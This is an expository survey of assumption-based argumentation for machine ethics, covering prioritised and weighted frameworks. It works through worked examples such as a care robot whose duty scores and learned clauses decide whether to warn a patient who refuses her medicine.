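Nora's case has the same form as an example by Čyras and Toni that ranks trust instead of duties. Ann expects the Dutch to vote to leave the European Union in a possible referendum, and Bob expects them to vote to stay. Carl trusts Bob more than he trusts Ann, and he is also more confident that there may be a referendum than he is in Ann, so he accepts Bob's forecast. He can dismiss Ann's forecast as probably wrong. Nora has no such grounds for dismissing her loyalty, which Ross would say still gives her a reason to act, but ABA+ drops it in the same way as it drops Ann's forecast.

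### When no complete extension is left

An attack in plain ABA always targets a single assumption. A reverse attack can target several assumptions together without targeting any of them individually. For example, *h* attacks {l, c} but attacks neither {l} nor {c}.

Suppose the encoder forgets the rule for *tell*. The only conflict left is the reverse attack of *h* on {l, c}. Nothing attacks *h*, *l* or *c* individually, so a complete extension would have to contain all three, but the set of all three attacks itself. There is therefore no complete extension, and so no stable or grounded one. Omitting a contrary rule in the patient's case produced a definite but unsupported verdict, whereas here it leaves several of the tests with no answer.

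There are still two preferred extensions, {h, l} and {h, c}. The second defends *l*, since nothing attacks *l*, but adding *l* to it would create a conflict. This never happens in a flat framework of plain ABA, where an admissible set stays admissible if we add an assumption it defends. Researchers call that result the *Fundamental Lemma*, and many of the relations between the tests depend on it.

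Čyras and Toni restore it with a condition based on *contraposition*, the inference from "if p, then q" to "if not q, then not p". In ABA, contraposition means that if a set of assumptions derives the contrary of *b*, then replacing any member *x* with *b* gives a set that can derive the contrary of *x*. *Weak Contraposition* requires this only when the set contains an assumption ranked below *b*, and only for one of the set's lowest-ranked members. In Nora's case, *l* and *c* derive the contrary of *h*, and *l* is the low-ranked member. So *h* and *c* must derive the contrary of *l*, which is what the missing rule did.

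Čyras and Toni prove that a flat framework with Weak Contraposition has at least one preferred extension, exactly one grounded extension and exactly one ideal extension, and that all of these are complete. As in plain ABA, it may have no stable extension.

Weak Contraposition can require strange rules when some assumptions are duties and others are about what happened. If Nora ranks the presumption *c* below both duties, ABA+ reverses both attacks and there is again no complete extension. Weak Contraposition then requires the rule mistaken ← h, l. Adding it makes {h, l} the only stable extension, but Nora then concludes that she was mistaken about Tom because otherwise her duties would conflict, which is wishful thinking. She could avoid this by not ranking *c* below the duties that depend on it.

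### Contraposition without reversal

If contraposition always holds, reversal may be unnecessary. *Simple Contrapositive Assumption-Based Argumentation Part II* (Arieli and Heyninck, 2021) studies frameworks built on logics with contraposition, such as classical logic. The contrary of an assumption is its negation. Each assumption has a number, with lower numbers for higher priority, and a function such as the maximum, minimum or sum combines the numbers in a set into one value. An attack succeeds only if the value of the assumptions it needs is no greater than the target's. Weaker attacks fail and are not reversed.

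Deleting attacks let the traveller accept two conflicting duties, but contraposition replaces the deleted attacks with others. If a set is too weak to defeat an assumption, that assumption can take the place of one of the set's members and help the others defeat the replaced member. This requires the function to be *reversible*, meaning that whenever a set is no stronger than its target, replacing some member with the target gives a set at least as strong as that member. Arieli and Heyninck prove that every conflict-free set is then consistent.

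Unlike the maximum and minimum, the sum is not reversible. Suppose three assumptions each have value 1, and any two of them rule out the third. Each pair sums to 2, which makes it too weak to attack an assumption with value 1. No attack succeeds, so a reasoner would accept all three assumptions even though they are inconsistent.

Under the maximum, a set is as strong as its weakest member, and the stable and preferred extensions coincide. Arieli and Heyninck prove that these extensions are Gerhard Brewka's *preferred subtheories*. To find them, one compares the largest consistent sets of assumptions level by level, starting with the highest priority. One set ranks above another if, at the first level where they differ, it contains all the other's assumptions from that level and at least one more. In Nora's case, *h* and *c* are on the first level and *l* is on the second. The largest consistent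 sets are {h, l}, {h, c} and {l, c}. Only {h, c} contains both first-level assumptions, so she tells the manager, as in ABA+.

A ranking by levels can also leave part of a decision open. In Arieli and Heyninck's last example, the owner of a building may add a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building all three would raise the rent. The tenants most want to avoid a higher rent, and next want to avoid having two sports facilities. The result is a car park and one sports facility, but the ranking does not determine whether that facility is the pool or the tennis court.

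Under the grounded semantics, however, a prioritised framework of this kind may have no single most cautious position, because it can have two minimal complete extensions.

### From verdicts back to a ranking

So far the ranking has been an input, but people are often surer of a verdict than of how they rank the considerations behind it. *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2020) presents an algorithm that starts from a desired conflict-free set of conclusions and lists every set of preferences between assumptions from which it follows under a given test.

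Nora's framework is small enough to do this by hand. If ties are allowed, there are thirteen ways to rank three assumptions.

| Ranking | Number of rankings | Stable extensions in ABA+ |
|---|---|---|
| l below h, and c not below l | 4 | {h, c} |
| h below l, and c not below h | 4 | {l, c} |
| h and l level, and c not below them | 2 | {h, c} and {l, c} |
| c below both h and l | 3 | none |

If *tell* is the settled verdict, four rankings remain. All four put honesty above loyalty, but they differ on whether honesty outranks the presumption that Tom took the money, a comparison that doesn't affect what she does.

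For larger problems, it is useful to know whether any suitable ranking exists before looking for one. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, study this for abstract arguments, which the user labels as accepted, rejected or undecided. They consider four ways in which preferences can affect attacks, including reversal and deletion, and show that in most cases a program can answer the question in polynomial time, without trying every ranking. When preferences reverse attacks, a suitable ranking exists if and only if three conditions hold:

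- Accepted arguments have attacks only to or from rejected ones.
- Every rejected argument attacks an accepted argument, or an accepted argument attacks it.
- Every connected group of undecided arguments contains a cycle of attacks.

The direction of the attacks doesn't matter for the first two conditions, because a ranking can reverse any attack that points the wrong way. So if a verdict leaves nothing undecided, some ranking can produce any given conflict-free set of arguments that conflicts with every argument outside it. For example, if each of the traveller's duties counts as a single argument, one ranking supports stopping at the accident and another supports driving on.

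Finding a ranking that fits one verdict is therefore weak evidence that anyone reasoned from that ranking. A ranking that fits someone's verdicts in many different cases would be more informative, and a program could try to learn such a ranking from those verdicts.

### The same ranking in another situation

Perhaps no ranking of duties is right in every situation. Suppose Tom is hiding in Nora's flat, and his violent brother comes to the door and asks whether Tom is there. Let *c* now be the presumption that Tom is in the flat. The rules and the ranking are the same as before, so Nora tells the brother that Tom is there. If she ranks loyalty above honesty instead, she protects Tom from his brother, but she also covers up the theft in the earlier case.

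One reply is that a ranking can be partial. If Nora doesn't rank honesty against loyalty, and doesn't rank *c* below either, ABA+ gives both {h, c} and {l, c} in each situation. This avoids a wrong verdict but gives her no guidance, even about the brother, where the answer is obvious. ABA+ allowed partial rankings from the start. Arieli and Heyninck's 2021 results require every assumption to be ranked on a single scale, but their 2023 paper extends the approach to partial orders.

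A better reply is that the ranking can depend on the circumstances. Nora could rank loyalty above honesty when telling the truth would put Tom in danger, and honesty above loyalty when he has stolen something. Gaertner and Toni's approach allows both conditions to be written as rules. But ABA+ takes the ranking as given, so someone would have to choose the right one before running the program. In 2021, Arieli and Heyninck left conditional preferences to future work.

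Conditional rankings can conflict too. Under Gaertner and Toni's weather rules, each norm would outrank the other if it rained while the sun was shining. Gaertner and Toni assume that the comparisons never contradict each other. If they did, the facts would imply the defeat of both norms, and the agent would follow neither. The same would happen to Nora if Tom had stolen the money from his brother, because both of her conditions would then hold. She could settle this case by adding that danger matters more than theft. But she might want the opposite answer if the danger were slight and Tom had taken his brother's life savings.

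## A care robot that learned from ethicists' judgments

Nora had to state a ranking before ABA+ could use it. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, instead have ethicists judge particular pairs of actions, and a program generalises from their verdicts. What the program learns guides a robot that helps to care for an elderly person. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated and a physical version of the robot. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) translated the robot's decisions into ABA so that it could justify them.

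### Six actions, seven duties

The robot can *charge* its battery, *remind* the patient to take her medicine, which it brings to her, or *engage* her if she hasn't moved for a while. It can *warn* her that it will report her if she refuses her medicine or doesn't respond, and it can *notify* an overseer. It can also *seek task*, which means going back to wait for something to do.

The robot represents its situation as ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low and whether the patient has refused her medicine. A decision tree built from the project ethicist's examples uses these perceptions to score every action on each of seven duties, from −2 (violates the duty a lot) to 2 (satisfies it a lot).

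Suppose the patient's medicine is due, the robot has reminded her, and she has refused. The battery is full. Liao and colleagues give these scores:

| Duty | warn | notify | seek task | charge | engage | remind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay ready | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Minimise harm | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Do good | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
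| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers reflect several moral judgments, including that reporting the patient infringes her autonomy more than warning her does, and that leaving her alone does her some harm. It is less clear why seeking a task should be the only action scored as doing her good. None of the ten perceptions records what the medicine is for or whether she is competent, so the scores would be the same whether she refused a vitamin pill or insulin.

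### Ten clauses learned from verdicts

To choose between actions, the robot needs a principle that determines which scores matter more. A program called GenEth learns such a principle from cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) illustrates this with a car that can take control from its driver. In a simplified version, the car's three duties are to prevent collisions, stay in its lane and respect the driver's autonomy.

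In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver in control. The two actions differ only on autonomy, so subtracting the scores for taking control from the scores for leaving the driver alone gives (0, 0, 2). GenEth also stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as a negative case, which the principle must not cover. GenEth starts with a clause with the lowest possible lower bounds, (−2, −2, −2), and raises them until the clause no longer covers the negative case, which gives (−2, −2, −1).

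In another case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist thinks the car should take over. The difference is now (0, 2, −2). No single clause could cover both verdicts without also covering the reverse of the earlier verdict, so GenEth produces two clauses, (−2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, −2). Under the second clause, an action that scores at least one point higher on staying in lane is preferable, however much it reduces the driver's autonomy.

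If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth requires the ethicist to distinguish them by adding a duty or using a finer scale for an existing one. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions that ethicists genuinely disagree about.

The care robot's principle has ten clauses:

| Clause | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Minimise non-interaction | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility |
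|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| u2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

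One action is preferable to another if the differences between their scores reach every bound in at least one clause. A bound of −4 excludes nothing, because no two scores can differ by more than four points. Clause u7 has this bound for readiness and autonomy, so an action can satisfy the clause however much worse it does on either. The action must do at least one point better on minimising harm, and it can lose at most one point on commitments, two on doing good and none on preventing immobility.

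### Why the robot warns her

Four of the six actions satisfy at least one duty in this situation. Subtracting their scores in pairs, with the duties in the same order as before, gives these differences.

| Comparison | Difference | Clause met |
|---|---|---|
| warn − notify | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | u5, also u3 |
| warn − seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −1, 0) | u7 |
| warn − charge | (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) | u7, also u10 |
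| notify − seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0) | u7 |
| notify − charge | (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −2, 0) | u7, also u10 |
| seek task − charge | (0, −2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | u4 |

None of the reverse differences satisfies any clause. Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, so the milder action is preferred. The comparison between warning and seeking a task is closer, because warning does two points less good, the most that u7 allows.

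In the earlier cases, the assumptions were mostly principles or duties. Here, each assumption is that the ethical consequences of one action are acceptable. Liao and colleagues use the whole list of scores as the assumption and its negation as the contrary. With *warn_ok* for the assumption about warning, *warn_fails* for its contrary, and similar names for the other actions, the rules are:

```
warn         ← warn_ok
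notify       ← notify_ok
seek         ← seek_ok
charge       ← charge_ok
notify_fails ← u5, warn_ok
seek_fails   ← u7, warn_ok
charge_fails ← u7, warn_ok
seek_fails   ← u7, notify_ok
charge_fails ← u7, notify_ok
charge_fails ← u4, seek_ok
```

*warn_ok* attacks the other three assumptions, and nothing attacks it. So the only stable extension is {warn_ok}, and *warn* follows from it. The attacks form no cycle, so every test gives the same answer, as in the accident case.

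The scores can favour a different action in other situations. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* gives an example from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) in which reminding the patient scores 1 on honouring commitments and each of the five alternatives scores −1. Clause u8 then favours reminding over all of them.

Liao and colleagues write no action rule for reminding or engaging after the refusal, because neither satisfies a duty. The omission makes no difference here, since warning is preferable to both. In other cases, however, this filter could remove an action that violates no duty and leave only actions that do some good but more harm.

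They are also inconsistent about the status of the learned clauses. They describe the clauses as assumptions, then declare only the scores to be assumptions, yet u5 and u7 still appear among the premises of arguments. If only the scores were assumptions, the last six rules could never apply, because no rule derives the clauses. There would then be no attacks, and the robot would have to perform all four actions at once. Entering the clauses as facts solves the problem.

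Entering the clauses as assumptions would also work, and would let someone challenge them individually. An overseer might object to u7 because it ignores the patient's autonomy, and add a rule that defeats it. No remaining clause would then favour either warning or seeking a task over the other, so the framework would accept both actions together. The verdict that the robot should warn the patient, and not leave her alone, therefore depends entirely on u7.

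### When clauses conflict

Liao and colleagues call an action a *solution* if it can come first when the clauses rank the actions. They prove that if there is only one solution, the framework has exactly one complete extension, which is also the grounded one. If there are several solutions, each has an extension that supports it, so each holds credulously.

In their second situation, the robot's sensors report that its battery is low, fully charged and abnormal. A separate ABA framework works out the facts first, with *low*, *full* and *normal* as assumptions. Under its rules, a low battery is not full, and a full battery is not low if it is normal. The report that the battery is abnormal defeats *normal*, so *full* can no longer attack *low*, while *low* still attacks *full*. The robot concludes that the battery is low, and charging now scores 2 on readiness instead of 1.

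Subtracting the scores for seeking a task from those for charging then gives (0, 3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), which meets u9 exactly. The reverse subtraction gives (0, −3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), which meets u4. Liao and colleagues write that the rules stay the same, but their scores require one more, seek_fails ← u9, charge_ok. With that rule added, the two assumptions attack each other. Warning still defeats both, so the verdict doesn't change. If the robot could neither warn nor notify anyone, there would be two stable extensions and an empty grounded extension.

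Liao and colleagues see no ethical justification for choosing one action over the other in such a case. But u4 and u9 can both apply only if no ethicist judged a pair of actions with these scores, because GenEth's clauses cover every verdict that an ethicist gave and never cover its reverse. Asking an ethicist would therefore be better than choosing at random.

Some pairs of actions satisfy no clause. Suppose one action scores two points higher than another on beneficence, one point lower on autonomy, and the same on everything else. The first action would be preferable under clause u4 only if it scored no lower on autonomy, and the second would be preferable under u3 only if it scored at most one point lower on beneficence. Neither action attacks the other, so the framework can accept both, even though the robot can't perform them together. The proof that accepted actions are exactly the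 solutions assumes that every pair satisfies at least one clause. This pair involves a conflict between beneficence and autonomy, as did the case of Baldi and colleagues' patient.

### A reason or a trace

Liao and colleagues cite u7 and the scores to explain why the robot warns the patient instead of charging. In their explanation, preventing some harm is preferable to staying ready, even if it somewhat reduces autonomy. This is more than a record of the computation, because a nurse would recognise preventing harm as a reason to warn someone and could dispute whether a warning really prevents any.

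But the part about autonomy is less well supported than it sounds. GenEth sets every bound as low as possible and raises one only if that helps to exclude a negative case. The −4 for autonomy in u7 is a starting value that the program never had to change, so it doesn't show that any ethicist thought preventing slight harm justifies any intrusion. Perhaps nobody gave the program a case in which a slight risk came with a severe intrusion. If the patient asks why her refusal doesn't settle the matter, an answer based on this clause would present a default setting as a moral judgment.

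Tracing the clause to the cases it was learned from would help. Anderson and Anderson regard this as a major advantage of their method, since someone can then defend an action by analogy with a case on which ethicists agreed. Liao and colleagues leave this link to future work, so arguments in their framework can cite the clause but not the cases behind it. Even with the link, a stored case contains only scores and a verdict, so a patient could still reasonably want to ask the ethicist for reasons. Ross might not have expected more, because he thought no principle derives an actual duty from prima facie ones.

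Some evidence suggests that the learned principles match ethicists' judgments. Anderson and Anderson put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, covering medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. About 60% of the questions came from training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, and the program never disagreed with a majority. The most contested question was whether to try again to change a patient's mind, which Dyoub and Lisi's robot also faced. Anderson and Anderson say that a machine is less likely to be used for such a sensitive decision.

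That test didn't cover the choice among the care robot's six actions. Liao and colleagues expect formal justifications to make people trust the robot more. They cite earlier research in which justifications changed users' attitudes to expert systems more than other kinds of explanation did. They don't report any test of their own with patients or carers.

### Learning how much reasons weigh

A simpler approach would be to learn one weight for each duty and add up the weighted scores. Anderson and Anderson rejected this because they had proved in earlier work that such weights can't capture how duties interact. In the care robot's clauses, one point of good to the patient outweighs two points of readiness (u4), but four points of readiness outweigh two points of good (u9). Doubling both amounts reverses the verdict, which no fixed weights could do. The reversal makes some sense, since the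 robot needs a charged battery to help anyone.

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) give reasons weights that circumstances can change. An *amplifier* increases a reason's weight, an *attenuator* reduces it, and an *undercutter* removes it. For example, a nearly flat battery could amplify the robot's reason to charge.

In their example, your mother has given you some cake and made you promise to eat it, and your hungry niece is looking at it. The promise and your own pleasure are each a reason of weight 2 to eat the cake. Your niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) are reasons to give it to her, but she stole a toy, which is a reason of weight 3 against. Eating the cake wins by 4 to 2. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which removes its weight, and you learn that your niece regrets the theft, which reduces that reason from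 3 to 1. Giving her the cake now wins by 4 to 2. Either change alone would have produced a tie. An undercutter would also suit a promise made at gunpoint, because duress cancels the promise's weight instead of outweighing it.

Alcaraz and colleagues use a *genetic algorithm* to learn the weights. It starts with ten lists of weights and scores each list by how many known verdicts the list reproduces. Over 100 rounds, it keeps the better lists, combines parts of some to make new ones, and changes some weights at random.

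They tested the algorithm on artificial cases, for which a program generated random reasons with hidden weights and calculated the correct verdicts. The algorithm learned from 200 cases and predicted the verdicts in 300 others. It was right about 90% of the time or better with 50 considerations, and more than 80% of the time with 100. Replacing up to 40% of the training verdicts with random ones hardly changed the results. This tolerance for inconsistent verdicts is a practical advantage over GenEth, which can't use contradictory verdicts until someone resolves them, but it could also hide a disagreement that ethicists ought to discuss.

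The weights seem to matter less than one might expect. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight, predictions were still right 62% to 73% of the time. Much of that accuracy came from the structure, meaning which facts count for or against which actions and which facts modify others. People have to supply that structure. The algorithm also predicted about as well when the verdicts came from a different formula for combining weights. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that it has found the weights people give to their reasons, let alone the right ones. Alcaraz and colleagues have not tried the method on real moral judgments.

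### Learning the rules themselves

A program can also learn the ABA rules, including new assumptions and contraries. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2024), in *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP*, start with an existing framework, some positive examples and some negative ones. Their program looks for a larger framework with at least one stable extension that supports all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. ("Brave" is another word for credulous.)

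Their example is a variant of the puzzle about Nixon. The initial rules say that Quakers are pacifists unless they are abnormal. Two people, *a* and *b*, are both Quakers and Republicans, but the examples say that *a* is a pacifist and *b* is not. The program first adds the specific fact that *b* is an abnormal Quaker. It then generalises this to a rule that Republicans are abnormal Quakers, which wrongly excludes *a*. So it adds a new assumption to the rule, called α, and learns when α fails:

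```
abnormal_quaker(X) ← republican(X), α(X)
c_α(X)             ← quaker(X), normal_quaker(X)
```

Here *c_α* is the contrary of α, and *abnormal_quaker* is the contrary of *normal_quaker*. For anyone who is both a Quaker and a Republican, the two assumptions attack each other. One stable extension accepts *normal_quaker* for *a* and α for *b*, which matches the examples.

De Angelis and colleagues prove that when the program succeeds, its solution is correct, and that under certain conditions it always stops. They also report that it performs well on standard benchmarks against ILASP, a leading system for learning logic programs.

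For ethics, the example is worrying because *a* and *b* have exactly the same recorded properties. If they were two patients refusing treatment, the learned rules would let the robot respect one refusal and override the other, with no difference between the patients to justify it. GenEth would have required the ethicist to find a difference. Sceptical acceptance would also rule this out, because when general rules treat *a* and *b* alike, any conclusion that holds for *a* in every extension also holds for *b* in every extension. The new assumption also has no meaning until a person interprets it. De Angelis and colleagues suggest reading α as "X is a normal Republican", but an explanation that cited α before anyone had interpreted it would be only a trace of the robot's reasoning.

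Later versions address some of these difficulties. *Greedy ABA Learning for Case-Based Reasoning* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025) presents a fully deterministic method for learning from labelled cases. The method gives the same results as AA-CBR, an existing argumentation method, when cases with the same features always have the same label, and it can also handle cases that conflict. *X-ABALearn: Argumentative Learning with Semantics à la Carte* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2026) extends the approach beyond a single semantics, as its subtitle indicates.

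In a workshop paper, De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025) return to the Nixon example. The learned rules can produce two frameworks that accept conflicting claims about him, so no conclusion can be drawn. De Angelis and her colleagues propose turning the learner into an agent that can act on its surroundings, which may include people and collections of data. An agent learning moral rules could then show an ethicist the two patients and ask what distinguishes them.

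## The patient's refusal with numbers attached

In the plain version of the patient's case, each principle formed a stable extension on its own, and the framework gave no reason to prefer giving the medicine to withholding it. Baldi and colleagues then extend ABA with weights, so that a program can account for how much danger the patient is in and how firmly she refuses. They choose the weights by hand, whereas Alcaraz and colleagues learn them from past verdicts.

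Baldi and colleagues put weights on the facts of the case rather than on the principles, because they want to avoid deciding in advance how much autonomy matters compared with beneficence. The weights pass from the facts to the arguments that use them, and from those arguments to attacks.

### From facts to attacks

In weighted ABA, the user sets an *inconsistency budget* β and may ignore attacks whose combined weight is at most β. The usual tests then apply to the remaining attacks. For example, a set is β-stable if it is stable after the user ignores some collection of attacks within the budget.

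This takes two operations, one for combining the weights within an argument and one for combining the weights of ignored attacks. Together they must form a *semiring*, which requires, among other things, that the first distribute over the second, as multiplication distributes over addition. Baldi and colleagues' program uses the minimum within an argument, so an attack weighs as much as the lightest fact it depends on. Assumptions have infinite weight, so they never lower the minimum. Across ignored attacks the program uses the maximum, so the combined weight of several ignored attacks is the weight of the heaviest.

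In a small abstract example, the assumptions *a* and *b* attack each other. The attack from *b* depends on a fact of weight 5, so it weighs 5. The attack from *a* depends on the same fact and on an intermediate conclusion of weight 3, so it weighs 3.

Ignoring an attack is always optional, so a larger budget can add acceptable positions but never remove any. If all the weights are positive, a budget of zero gives the same results as plain ABA.

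Earlier work on weighted argumentation usually adds up the weights of the ignored attacks, as does an introductory example in Baldi and colleagues' paper. In the example, *a* attacks *b* with weight 2, *b* attacks *c* with weight 1, and *c* attacks *a* with weight 4. With a budget of 3, Baldi and colleagues ignore the attacks on *b* and *c* and mistakenly conclude that {a, b} is stable. Only the attack from *c* on *a* remains, so the stable set is {b, c}. The set {a, b} is also acceptable within this budget, but only if the user ignores just the attack on *b*, because *b* must still attack *c* to exclude it.

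Under the maximum, ignoring both attacks would require a budget of 2 instead of 3. The difference is greater in a large framework, where ignoring fifty attacks of weight 7 would require the same budget as ignoring one. Baldi and colleagues could not keep the minimum and switch to addition for the budget, because the minimum does not distribute over addition.

### A risk of 7 and a refusal of 9

The weighted version of the patient's case has the same assumptions and contraries as before. The fact *risk*, with a weight of 7, replaces *high_risk*, and *refuses* has a weight of 9:

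```
refuses            ←                              weight 9
risk               ←                              weight 7
give               ← risk, act_beneficently
withhold           ← refuses, respect_autonomy
autonomy_yields    ← give, refuses
beneficence_yields ← withhold, risk
```

The two principles attack each other by the same derivations as before. Each derivation uses both the risk and the refusal, whose weights are 7 and 9, so both attacks have the smaller weight, 7.

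With a budget below 7, the stable extensions are the same two as in plain ABA. With a budget of 7, the user can ignore both attacks, and the set containing both principles becomes a third stable extension. Baldi and colleagues then compare the acts. *Give* weighs 7 because it depends on the risk, and *withhold* weighs 9 because it depends on the refusal. They conclude that the case slightly favours withholding the medicine, though a person could overrule this.

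The budget does not affect that recommendation. Both attacks always have the same weight, the smaller of the two numbers, so any budget large enough to ignore one attack is large enough to ignore the other instead. Adding or multiplying the weights within an argument would also make the two attacks equal. The table uses a scale from 0 to 100 because the program accepts only whole numbers.

| Risk | Refusal | Weight of each attack, and budget needed to accept both principles | Heavier act |
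|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 70 | withhold |
| 90 | 70 | 70 | give |
| 95 | 90 | 90 | give |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | withhold |

Swapping the scores in the top row reverses the recommendation but doesn't change the attacks or the budget. Each act's weight is the score of one fact, so comparing 7 with 9 doesn't require a framework.

The risk of 95 in the third row is Baldi and colleagues' own figure for the patient whose risk they labelled *very high*. In the weighted example, they assume a risk of 0.7 for a patient with the same ratings. If they had used their earlier figure, the program would have favoured giving her the medicine.

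Plain ABA does not let several reasons add up, and attaching numbers does not change this. Suppose the medicine also has mild side effects, with a weight of 2, and a third principle of avoiding harm supports withholding it. By the definition, beneficence then faces two attacks, weighing 7 and 2, but the weight of ignoring both is still only 7. The program as printed in the paper does worse, because it passes on the smallest weight that any derivation gives to *withhold*. It therefore counts the attack from autonomy as 2 as well, so adding a weak reason for withholding the medicine would make the strong reason easier to ignore.

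### Making the budget choose between acts

The third extension doesn't settle what the robot should do either, because it supports both *give* and *withhold*, and the robot can't do both. The contraries of both principles also follow from it. Its cost is still informative, since a cost of 1 would show that the conflict is slight: either the danger is small or the patient hardly objects. Baldi and colleagues add that ignoring some attacks can produce a position where plain ABA has none, which could help a person see what is at stake.

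An encoder could fix this by making the acts assumptions. Let *give* and *withhold* each be the contrary of the other, keep the two weighted facts, and replace the other rules with these:

```
autonomy_yields    ← give, refuses
beneficence_yields ← withhold, risk
```

The attacks between the two acts don't depend on any facts, so they have infinite weight, and no finite budget can remove them. The attack from *give* on respect for autonomy has a weight of 9, and the attack from *withhold* on beneficence has a weight of 7.

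| Budget | Stable extensions |
|---|---|
| below 7 | {give, act_beneficently} and {withhold, respect_autonomy} |
| 7 or 8 | the same two, and {withhold, respect_autonomy, act_beneficently} |
| 9 or more | all of these, and {give, respect_autonomy, act_beneficently} |

Every position now contains exactly one act, and the budget distinguishes between the positions. A user who wants to keep both principles needs a budget of 7 to overlook the danger of withholding the medicine, or 9 to overlook the patient's refusal. This is close to what Baldi and colleagues say the weights are for: letting a person judge how serious a violation she is willing to accept. The drawback is that the principles no longer prescribe any acts and only determine which acts violate them. The result still depends on whether 7 and 9 measure comparable things.

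### What a risk score measures

The risk score is meant to come from Dyoub and Lisi's fuzzy system, in which the doctor and the robot each rate the patient from 0 (good) to 10 (bad). Each category, such as low or medium, is a trapezoid with corners *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. A rating's degree of membership in a category is 0 up to *a*, rises to 1 at *b*, stays at 1 until *c*, and falls back to 0 at *d*. The categories overlap, so a rating can be partly low and partly medium.

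The handwritten rules apply to the extent that their conditions hold, and together they produce a shape over the risk scale from 0% to 100%. The program reduces this shape to one number by finding its centre:

```
risk = Σ μ(x)·x / Σ μ(x)
```

Here μ(x) is the height of the shape at x. In Dyoub and Lisi's example, a severity of 3.5 and a mental rating of 2 give a risk of 35%, between low and medium.

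This percentage is a position on a scale whose categories the designers drew, not a probability. No data on patients went into it, so a risk of 35% doesn't mean that 35 out of 100 such patients would come to harm. The formula also keeps the risk score below 100%, because it takes the centre of a shape with some width, and that centre lies inside the shape. The score for the refusal has no such limit. Someone can set it at 100%, and the refusal would then outweigh any risk.

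People who accept the same risk score may still disagree about how much risk is too much. In the newer system, fEDM+, Dyoub and Lisi compare the robot's choice with the expectations of a clinician, a hospital ethics board, and a patient advocate. All three accept the patient's refusal when the risk is below 50%. The clinician wants the robot to try again at once when the risk is 60% or higher, the ethics board when it is above 70%, and the patient advocate when it is above 80%. Between 50% and their own thresholds, they want it to try again later.

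In the test case, the risk was 63.1% and the system recommended trying again at once. The clinician agreed, while the board and the advocate preferred to wait. The system also scores how closely its output matches each party's standard. It scored 0.81 for the clinician, who required 0.85, and 0.49 for both the board, which required 0.80, and the advocate, who required 0.75.

Dyoub and Lisi propose raising some of the *certainty factors*, the numbers that represent how confident the experts are in each rule. They would raise the rule for trying again at once from 0.9 to 0.95, and the rule for trying again later from 0.7 to 0.9. This may be reasonable calibration if the aim is to match stakeholders' expectations. But agreement produced by adjusting the numbers is not evidence that the numbers are right. It is also unclear whether a doctor's confidence in a rule should rise because a hospital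 board would like a different result.

### Whether danger and refusal share a scale

Baldi and colleagues use 9 to measure how reluctant the patient is to take her medicine, but reluctance is a doubtful measure of how much her refusal should count. A frightened patient may refuse violently and a well-informed patient who has thought about it for weeks may refuse quietly, yet most defenders of autonomy would give the quiet refusal at least as much weight.

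Even with a better measure of refusal, someone would have to relate it to danger. The minimum and maximum use only the order of the numbers, so a designer doesn't have to judge whether a risk of 8 is twice as bad as a risk of 4, but does have to judge whether a given level of risk matters more than a given level of refusal. If the designer relabelled the levels of risk, keeping them in the same order, so that 7 became 9.5, the program would switch to favouring giving the patient her medicine, even though nothing about her had changed.

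Putting both scores on the same ten-point scale determines how much danger offsets a given degree of refusal. When the program compares the acts, doubling every risk score has the same effect as doubling the importance of beneficence. Baldi and colleagues avoid stating how much each principle matters, but their recommendation depends on the principles' relative importance.

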